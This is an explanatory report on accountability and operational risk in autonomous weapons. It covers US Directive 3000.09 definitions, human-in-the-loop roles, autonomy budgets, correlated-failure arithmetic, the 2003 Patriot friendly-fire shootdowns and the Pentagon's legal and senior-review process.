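# Accountability and operational risk when autonomous systems are deployed at scale

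## Autonomous systems and the people answerable for them

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, mostly to defend ships and bases. They now want far more armed drones and targeting software, and the United States is preparing a military command devoted to them. These plans carry operational risk, which is the chance that a system fails in use multiplied by the damage it does before someone stops it. They also raise a problem of accountability, because when a weapon that nobody was steering kills the wrong people, it is often unclear who should have to explain what happened and bear the consequences.

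### Definitions

Most debates use terms from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its categories depend on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and an engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. An "operator-supervised" weapon lets a person break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it is still autonomous if it needs no order to select and engage a target.

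A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may find and track candidates, time the shot and home in on its own, as long as a person chooses the target. A specific target group has to be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. A missile that an operator sends after four tanks on a road is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same missile is autonomous if it searches for and attacks any tank in a valley.

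The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is not firm. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is doubtful that a person still chose the targets, and unclear whether the commander who approved the strike is accountable for what the drones hit. The directive's wording also blurs the boundary. It defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select targets, but as semi-autonomous if its owners *intend* it to engage only what an operator has selected, so one machine can fit both definitions.

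A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. The directive applies only to weapons, so it covers a homing missile that strikes a building but not a stand-alone program that nominates that building and hundreds of others for attack.

Other states do not share these definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that works by consensus. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, and Just Security attributes the failure to reach one partly to the dispute over terms. The American text may also change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous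 Weapons Rules* reported that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days to do so, but the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

### One strike, step by step

Soldiers and diplomats more often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, the sequence of steps that makes up a strike.

Suppose a surveillance drone passes over a wood near a front line and its camera picks up a warm shape under the trees (detect). An analyst or image-recognition software classifies the shape as a mobile rocket launcher rather than a farm lorry (identify). The launcher, out of everything in view, becomes the target (select). A commander considers the law, the danger to a nearby farmhouse and the rules of engagement, which set out when, where, against whom and how forces may use force, and authorises the strike (approve).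 A loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles before diving at its target, hits the launcher (engage). The surveillance drone returns to check the damage and whether anyone else was hurt (assess).

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine proposes, person confirms | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
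| Select | Person | Machine, unless a person objects | Machine |
| Approve | Person approves this target | Person approves the mission beforehand and can veto a target | Person approves the mission beforehand |
| Engage | Machine or person | Machine, and a person can abort | Machine |
| Assess | Person, often with software | Person, often with software | Person, if any sensor can still see the place |

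The Congressional Research Service matches three phrases that do not appear in the directive to the directive's categories: "in the loop" means semi-autonomous, "on the loop" means operator-supervised, and "out of the loop" means fully autonomous. All three categories involve human approval, but they differ in when it happens and what the commander knows at the time. With a person out of the loop, the commander still decides whether to launch the weapon and where and for how long it may search, but approves a description of a target without having seen the target.

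American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean manual control of the weapon. The government has deliberately left "appropriate" without a fixed meaning, reasoning that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting.

Under US doctrine, the human role is also expected to shift. A Bloomberg report of June 2026, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, described new targeting guidance that the military had adopted in April without telling the public. It describes humans initiating actions at present, and future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", a move from the first column of the table to the second. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not autonomously select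 or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This reply about current practice is compatible with the plans for future systems.

### What is in use now

In the most modest form of autonomy, a person picks the target and the weapon guides itself over the last stretch. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, an operator flew the drone and gave up control only for the final dive. Ukraine went further in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio link, prioritise targets by onboard vision and detonate by itself. Radio jamming makes such functions attractive, because a drone that needs its pilot to the end is useless once the link fails.

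Defensive guns and interceptors usually have a human on the loop. The Phalanx gun on US warships can track and fire at an incoming missile automatically, since a sailor may have only seconds to react. Newer systems, such as the AI-powered interceptor system Merops, which NATO demonstrated with live fire in Poland in November 2025, apply the idea to drones. The directive requires senior review of autonomous weapons but exempts supervised ones that defend ships or bases against objects rather than people.

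American forces use target-recommendation software more widely than its name or legal status might suggest. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer, found that the US military's AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that these applications have significantly increased the speed and scale of US air strikes in Iran. If Steckler is right, the software with the greatest effect on recent American strikes falls largely outside the directive's definitions.

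Weapons that pick their own targets are rare but not new. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia began using in February 2025, can find, select and attack targets with no operator. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from Russia's opponent in the war. Analysts also dispute whether a Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked on its own in Libya, as a 2021 UN report suggested it might have.

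The American position is harder to establish. US policy does not prohibit such weapons, and officials have not confirmed whether the country has any. Just Security found no reports that the US has deployed an offensive one. It also gives an example of how little a drone's hardware determines the human's role. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. A change of procedure could remove that decision from the operator without requiring a new aircraft.

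### What "at scale" means

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme that aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By April 2026 it had a successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon planned to spend nearly $55 billion on the group in a single year (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The US defence budget request for fiscal year 2026 was the first to give autonomy its own section. An official put the sum at $13.4 billion in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget* gives the total request as $1.01 trillion. The autonomy category is broad. About $9.4 billion of it was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, and many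 of those have a pilot on the ground throughout the flight. The money is also spread across hundreds of separate programmes, as Sherman (2025) found in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*.

The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the previous $225.9 million. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The request is not directly comparable with the earlier $13.4 billion, which covers a category of spending across the department rather than a single office.

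The money has not been secured either. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, a second name the Pentagon has used since September 2025, shows that $350.0 billion of a $1,450.0 billion total was to be mandatory funding. The administration sought it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not work and said the administration would look for other routes, as Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reported. The spending itself has support in Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion above the discretionary request for a group of priorities that includes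 drones and counter-drone technology, and warns that one-time funding will not be enough.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is in a similar position. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, with a target date of 1 October 2027. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like the Army's and Navy's to buy equipment and develop forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command is meant to get all the services to adopt autonomous and robotic systems quickly.

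A new command such as the Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) needs a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee included one in its version of the annual defence policy bill in June, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). By December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the bill as "tenuous". The command also depended on the reconciliation bill for its start-up money, as *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported. The Pentagon is still going ahead, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the department will propose a commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, if Congress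 passes no law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The Pentagon says it sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for its 2026 campaign against Iran (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). The numbers for the war in Ukraine are much larger. President Vladimir Putin said Russia produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025. These are the two governments' own figures. Most of the drones need a pilot, and Steckler concludes that drone autonomy, while improving, still requires significant pilot involvement. The totals show how many machines armies can build and lose, and so how many could become autonomous if the software improves, but not how many are autonomous today.

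### Who answers for a strike

Many people contributed to the strike on the rocket launcher. A developer wrote the recognition software and chose the images that trained it. A buyer, usually an official in a defence ministry, set the requirements and accepted the product, and a tester measured how often it confused lorries with launchers. The commander ordered the mission, and the operator launched the munition. A political leader approved the policy and the budget and sent the force to war.

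Under the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, the military departments must test the weapons and certify that operators are trained to use them. Commanders must use them in ways consistent with their design and testing, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive applies only within the department, so a private developer's obligations come chiefly from its contract.

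Hegseth's plans would bring the roles of developer, tester and operator closer together. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes rapid development cycles that join operators, engineers and companies, with purchasing decisions made nearer to the front line and weapons tested in realistic exercises and, when possible, combat. This may well produce better weapons sooner. But if the same small team modifies a drone, tests it and fights with it within a few weeks, an investigator will find it harder to establish who was acting in which role when a fault got through.

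This section distinguishes responsibility, accountability and liability, which people often use interchangeably. Responsibility means that one can fairly be blamed for an outcome or given a duty concerning it. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation.

Suppose the munition hits a farm lorry loaded with pipes and kills the driver. An engineer at the company knew that the software mistook such loads for rocket tubes but told no one. The commander followed every procedure and had no way to know. An inquiry calls the commander in, hears the explanation and takes no action. The commander is accountable but not to blame. The government pays the driver's family under a compensation law that requires no proof of fault, so it is liable whether or not any official did wrong. The engineer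 bears much of the responsibility for the death but may never have to answer questions about it.

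## How large numbers change the risk of failure

Deploying autonomous munitions in large numbers raises the risk of failure in two ways. More launches create more opportunities for an accident, and munitions running identical software can make the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. If ten thousand munitions carried the software that mistook a load of pipes for rocket tubes, the fault that killed one lorry driver could kill a great many people in an afternoon.

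### Damage before anyone can stop it

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argued that a comparison of two weapons has to include their "damage potential", the damage component of operational risk, as well as how often they fail. Damage potential grows with the power of the warhead, the amount of ammunition aboard, the speed of fire, the area within reach and the time a person needs to intervene.

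Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, illustrates the point with four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software. Two exist and two are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Who approves each target | Wrong strikes possible before someone can step in |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The operator who launches it | One |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | Nobody | One for each munition already in the air |
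| Semi-autonomous radar-hunting drone (hypothetical) | A remote controller | One |
| Fully autonomous radar-hunting drone (hypothetical) | Nobody | As many as the drone has missiles |

If the software in all four weapons confused friendly radars with enemy ones, the consequences would differ by weapon. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so it could hit a friendly radar only if one came into view in that time. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to call it back. The fully autonomous drone could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles.

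An autonomous weapon can therefore fail less often than a human-controlled one and still be more dangerous. Whether this is true of any real weapon depends on how much less often it fails and how much more damage its failures do, and Scharre gives no figures for either.

### The arithmetic of failure

Suppose an army launches 10,000 one-way drones, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrongful engagement. The expected number of wrongful engagements is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the failures are independent, so that one drone's error does not make another's more likely, the chance of no wrongful engagements is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. At least one is therefore almost certain. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the total typically differs from its average, is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. The army would usually see between 4 and 16 wrongful engagements, which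 is about two standard deviations either side of the average.

Now suppose that all 10,000 drones share one defect, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring on the day of the attack and makes every drone err when it does. The average is still 10 errors, but 999 attacks out of 1,000 have no errors, and in the remaining one all 10,000 drones hit the wrong thing. The standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 316.

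Real fleets fall between these extremes. For *n* drones that each fail with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)), where *ρ* is the correlation between any two drones' failures. The formula gives the first answer when *ρ* is 0 and the second when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of only 0.01 gives about 32, ten times the standard deviation for independent failures. Nobody would notice a correlation that small in a trial with a few dozen drones.

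A good record is also weak evidence against a shared fault. If all of an army's drones had the defect, the army could carry out 100 such attacks and still have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. This is one reason testers need very large samples.

The damage done before correction needs a separate sum:

wrongful engagements = errors per unit per minute × units affected × minutes to notice and halt

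A bad software update might cause each of 500 reusable armed drones to make a wrongful engagement every 50 minutes on average, or 0.02 per minute. If their operators need five minutes to notice and halt them, the drones would make 0.02 × 500 × 5 = 50 wrongful engagements. Halving the reaction time would prevent as many of these as halving the error rate. If jamming cuts the radio link and nobody can halt the drones for an hour, the total would rise to about 600, provided they carry enough missiles.

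One-way drones can each strike only once, so 500 of them can make at most 500 wrongful engagements, however long the operators take to respond. The rate also falls as fewer drones remain, so the expected total after an hour is about 350 rather than 600.

Five minutes is a realistic reaction time even for a crew in direct contact with its weapon. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and nearly hit a second jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* examined the near miss. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to the Navy inquiry quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

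Some drones cannot receive an order to halt, so their operators can only wait for the flight to end. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. It had cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself.

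### Where common faults come from

Shared software is the most obvious source of failures that affect many systems at once. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, though rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most such errors are harmless, but a few cause failures under conditions that no one tested. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, the onboard computer systems of all eight shut down. A spare F-22 would not have helped, because it would have run the same code.

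Shared training data can produce faults that nobody could find by reading the code. A neural network learns from examples instead of following written rules, and every copy inherits the gaps in those examples. Two manufacturers that trained on the same images could have the same blind spot in quite different products. Designers also cannot rely on a network's confidence score to reveal its errors. Scharre describes an experiment on networks that generally recognised objects about as well as people do. They labelled images resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other things, with more than 99.6% confidence.

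An update can put a new fault into every unit overnight. In 2012, a botched software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars. Weapons that keep learning after deployment would complicate this further because a certificate describes a system at one point in time, as Homeland Security News Wire points out. If each drone learned separately, the drones would come to behave differently, and their failures would become less alike but harder to predict. Pooling their data could spread a single learning error to all of them.

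Enemies look for faults that all copies of a system share. They may feed a weapon false signals, or exploit its predictable reactions, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". An enemy who captures one drone and finds a pattern that makes it attack friendly vehicles can use the pattern against every copy, and can save it for a major battle. The 0.1% in the example above would then be meaningless, because it applies only to failures that happen by chance.

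An enemy might also have a political reason to cause an accident by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon has fielded in haste. In a letter to Hegseth, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that friendly fire or civilian deaths could lead a host country to restrict American access to its bases and airspace.

Opposing systems may also trigger each other even when neither has a defect its owner could have found. Each side can test its own software, but not against the other side's, which is secret. If identical drones patrol a whole frontier, they will all react to the same provocation in the same way. Scharre fears that such reactions could escalate into a "flash war", like the stock market's sudden plunge in 2010, when trading programs worsened one another's effects. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but two armies have no equivalent authority to stop them. This is the most speculative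 source of common faults, because the case for it rests on an analogy between markets and battlefields.

### Normal accidents and the organisations that avoid them

The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* Scharre draws on, thought that no amount of care could remove these faults, at least from systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex in this sense when its parts affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee. It is tightly coupled when one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

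Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its warning light failed. This all took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Each failure was minor and preventable. Perrow claims that nobody can list all the combinations of failures in advance, so accidents in such systems, though rare, are "normal" over a long enough time.

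By this standard, a thousand one-way drones that fly separately are loosely coupled. They may share a fault, but one drone's failure does not cause the next. A swarm that shares target data is tightly coupled, because a false target reported by one drone becomes evidence for the others. Scharre sees human approval of each engagement as a way to loosen the coupling, because the system then cannot repeat a mistake until a person approves the next engagement.

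Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some institutions run dangerous, complex systems for decades with very few accidents. They train intensively, expect failure and learn from near misses. Scharre's example is SUBSAFE, a programme of strict controls on submarine design, materials, construction and testing that the US Navy set up after it lost USS Thresher in 1963. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Over the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

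Better technology probably explains part of that improvement, but the record still counts against the view that accidents are inevitable. It is less clear that drone forces could match it. Scharre notes that the Soviet and Russian submarine fleets had far more accidents, and he considers it effectively impossible to impose such standards on all autonomous weapons across many services and countries. A navy also has few submarines, keeps them for decades, and staffs them with crews whose lives depend on the hull. Hegseth's plan to modify cheap drones in rapid cycles close to the front would make SUBSAFE's slow, documented approvals difficult to copy.

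An accident does little to confirm Perrow's theory, because anything with some chance of failure will fail eventually. The theory is informative only if tightly coupled systems fail more often than equally hazardous, loosely coupled ones. Perrow agreed that more effort to reduce failures would "help a great deal". The practical disagreement is about whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept, which depends heavily on how much damage one accident can do.

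### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot crews had the task of intercepting ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Late on 22 March, by British military time, a Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the jet descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The British board of inquiry's explanation, given in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), was that the computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world rather than the threat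 known to exist in Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

A radio identification system should have caught the error. The battery sent the Tornado an electronic challenge and got no answer, most likely because the aircraft's equipment had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The crew of the battery could not try a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because they had not loaded the codes. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

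The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The American investigation also cleared the crew. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. The British board listed many more contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing codes and the planning of air routes. Its account is more useful for judging a large force, because a failed transponder endangers one aircraft, while over-broad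 criteria endanger any aircraft that descends towards a battery using them.

The second shootdown came 11 days later, on 2 April, when two Patriot missiles destroyed an F/A-18 near Karbala. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, aged 30, was flying back to an aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriots among his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings on how a mistake spread. One battery took the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and decided that it was the target. Each report made the other operators more confident. They believed they had three confirmations, but these were not independent. The military disciplined nobody,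 and the published summary does not explain why anyone mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

Accounts also differ on who or what fired. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch. According to a vaguer passage quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles went up, and the soldiers had violated the procedures for reaching that status. Scharre, relying partly on correspondence with an Army researcher, writes that the original track was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and that the battery was in an automatic mode. In his account, an operator who meant only to ready the battery caused it to fire, and the missile may then have locked on to a jet that happened to be nearby. The quoted passage is compatible with an automatic launch, but Scharre's claim that the original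 track was false contradicts the official finding.

More than one Patriot battery had false tracks. A press account in the AI Incident Database describes operators seeing incoming ballistic missiles on their screens where there was nothing, or where there was a friendly aircraft. The system sometimes corrected itself.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, explained why rare errors had become likely. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights among about 60 Patriot units, so the units may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. They engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, which means friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Yet the Patriot operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to these conditions.

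These figures can make the Patriot look safe or dangerous, depending on whether the shootdowns are compared with flights or engagements. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But the same two were 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable".

The board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing more data between air defence units and giving operators more control over the battery's actions. The British called for an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radio links, better software for classifying and matching tracks, and revised procedures.

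Scharre credits the people involved with preventing a worse outcome, since they could halt the system between engagements, whereas a Patriot that nobody could stop might have repeated the Tornado error many times. That seems right, but the protection was partial. White died even though the Army had kept its Patriots on standby after the Tornado's loss to prevent automatic engagements.

### The case for machines, and for many small ones

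People misidentify aircraft even without automation. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, though all six crew members survived (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). A Wall Street Journal account, relayed by Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), attributes all three losses to a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot who fired three missiles. On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

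The Kuwaiti case weakens Scharre's argument that human variety protects against repeated errors, because one person can repeat an error too. It does not overturn the argument, since the mistake was limited to one pilot's missiles and other pilots across the front did not make it at the same time.

Machines might well do better than people on average. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Scharre cites, has argued that robots could reduce civilian casualties. A machine does not tire or panic, and it can hold fire when doing so would endanger a soldier's life. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them. An unmanned battery could have waited for more information, at the risk of losing a radar.

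Suppose soldiers would make a wrongful engagement in 0.2% of 10,000 cases and machines in 0.1%, or about 20 for the soldiers and 10 for the machines. If the machines' failures are independent, the machines are the better choice. If one common fault causes all their failures, the machines are still better on average, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 wrongful engagements in one attack. Anyone who gives every wrongful engagement the same weight should still choose the machines, but a commander who could lose the war or start a larger one through a single disaster has a reason to accept the soldiers' worse average. The Patriot shootdowns did not change the course of the war, as Scharre says, but thousands of simultaneous errors might.

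Splitting a force into many cheap units can also reduce the danger. Scharre contrasts a pistol-armed quadcopter with a bomber that carries 40,000 pounds of weapons. Matching that load would take 10,000 drones with four-pound warheads, but a commander could launch them in groups of 100 and check the results before each new launch. A fault that is immediately apparent would then spoil 100 engagements instead of 10,000. Running different software in different groups would also limit how many engagements a single fault could spoil. However, staggered launches give up surprise, and several software versions cost more to maintain.

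To decide between these positions, investigators would need error rates for people and machines doing the same task in the same conditions. To calculate those rates, they would have to count the occasions when each had a friendly or civilian object in view and held fire, a number that the Defense Science Board could only put "in the millions" for the Patriot. They would also need the software version, training data, time and place of every failure to see whether failures cluster more than chance would predict. Finally, they would need the time from the first wrongful engagement to the halt, including cases where the radio link had failed. Clustering will be the hardest to measure because a fault shared by many machines but rarely triggered can stay hidden through years of normal use. Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from testers who deliberately try to trigger such faults.

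## Reviews and testing before a system is fielded

Testers have their best chance of triggering hidden faults before a weapon reaches combat units, when a failure means losing a drone and some time but no lives. Suppose a company offers the US Army a more independent version of the munition that struck the rocket launcher. An officer marks out a valley, and the munition searches it for up to 30 minutes and dives on any rocket launcher it recognises, without further human approval. Before soldiers can use the munition, it must pass a legal review, a programme of tests and two rounds of approval by senior officials, unless an exemption or waiver applies.

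### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is called a weapons review. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires a legal review whenever the department plans to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

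Part of the legal review is easy here because the munition carries an ordinary explosive warhead, which no treaty bans and which would not cause the needless suffering that the law forbids. It is harder to apply the rule against indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military target. For a guided bomb, a lawyer can look up how far from the aiming point it usually lands. But this munition's aim depends on whether its software can tell a launcher from a lorry loaded with pipes, so the lawyer needs test results that show its error rates in the terrain and weather where the army plans to use it.

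A lawyer may also clear the munition only for certain places, such as valleys that civilians have left. But the review covers a weapon's expected use, so a commander still has to judge whether each attack is lawful. The law sets no maximum error rate, so a legal weapon can still fail more often than an army would accept. Article 36 created no international inspector, and states need not publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough the reviews are.

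### Senior approval at the Pentagon

Directive 3000.09 adds a policy review for some autonomous weapons. It does not apply at all to mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Four groups of weapons fall under the directive but skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
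- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The munition fits none of these. It attacks instead of defending, and "any rocket launcher in the valley" is a type of target, not a specific group that an operator has selected. Three officials must therefore approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, are in both groups.

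| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third signature | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise it |
| Limits | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or stop or ask an operator | Operators and commanders have training on what the weapon can and cannot do |
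| Testing | Plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions, and engineers have shown that they can reprogramme the weapon quickly |
| After fielding | No check | A monitoring regime is in place |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the review |

The army could avoid all this by having an operator select each launcher, which would make the munition semi-autonomous. It would then have to document why the munition was exempt. A commander who later wanted to stop having an operator select each launcher would need specific approval, so on paper nobody can make an exempt weapon autonomous just by changing procedure.

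The first review can come rather late. Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, by which time a company may already be flying prototypes. Fielding is defined broadly as making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. Hegseth plans to test weapons in combat when possible. The directive does not address combat testing directly, but a munition flown against a real enemy is in operational use by any ordinary reading, so it should need the second approval even if its developers call the flight a test.

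The directive covers only weapons, so the munition would need six signatures from four officials, but a program that told the officer which valley to search would need none. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

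The Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons is more of a checklist than a barrier. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. It is hard to say how strictly officials apply the directive because, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it uses the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

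### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. A waiver does not remove the separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality, but no senior official would have to confirm that the army had met them before sending a munition to war.

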